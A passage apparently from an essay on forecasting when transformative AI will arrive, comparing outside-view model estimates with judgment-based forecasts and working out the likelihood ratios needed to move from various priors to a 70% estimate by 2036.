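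The five models together gave transformative or general AI a 27% chance of arriving by 2050, compared with 11% for Davidson's alone. Forecasts based on human judgment rather than an explicit model gave 57%. They weren't all about the same event. The forecasting group Samotsvety, for example, asked when an AI could pass as human in a test against a top-5% human who can consult experts. Wynroe and colleagues note that the group had recently moved its forecast to a much earlier date, largely because its members were relying less on outside-view models.

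Recent forecasts that use evidence about AI systems are even further from the prior. Benjamin Todd's rough estimates, for example, add up to about 70% for transformative AI before 2036. To move from 5% to 70%, a forecaster needs evidence about 44 times as likely if such AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. This ratio overstates the gap, because Todd's forecast covers more than AGI as Davidson defines it. A forecaster who starts from the log-uniform prior's 19% needs a ratio of only about ten to reach 70%.
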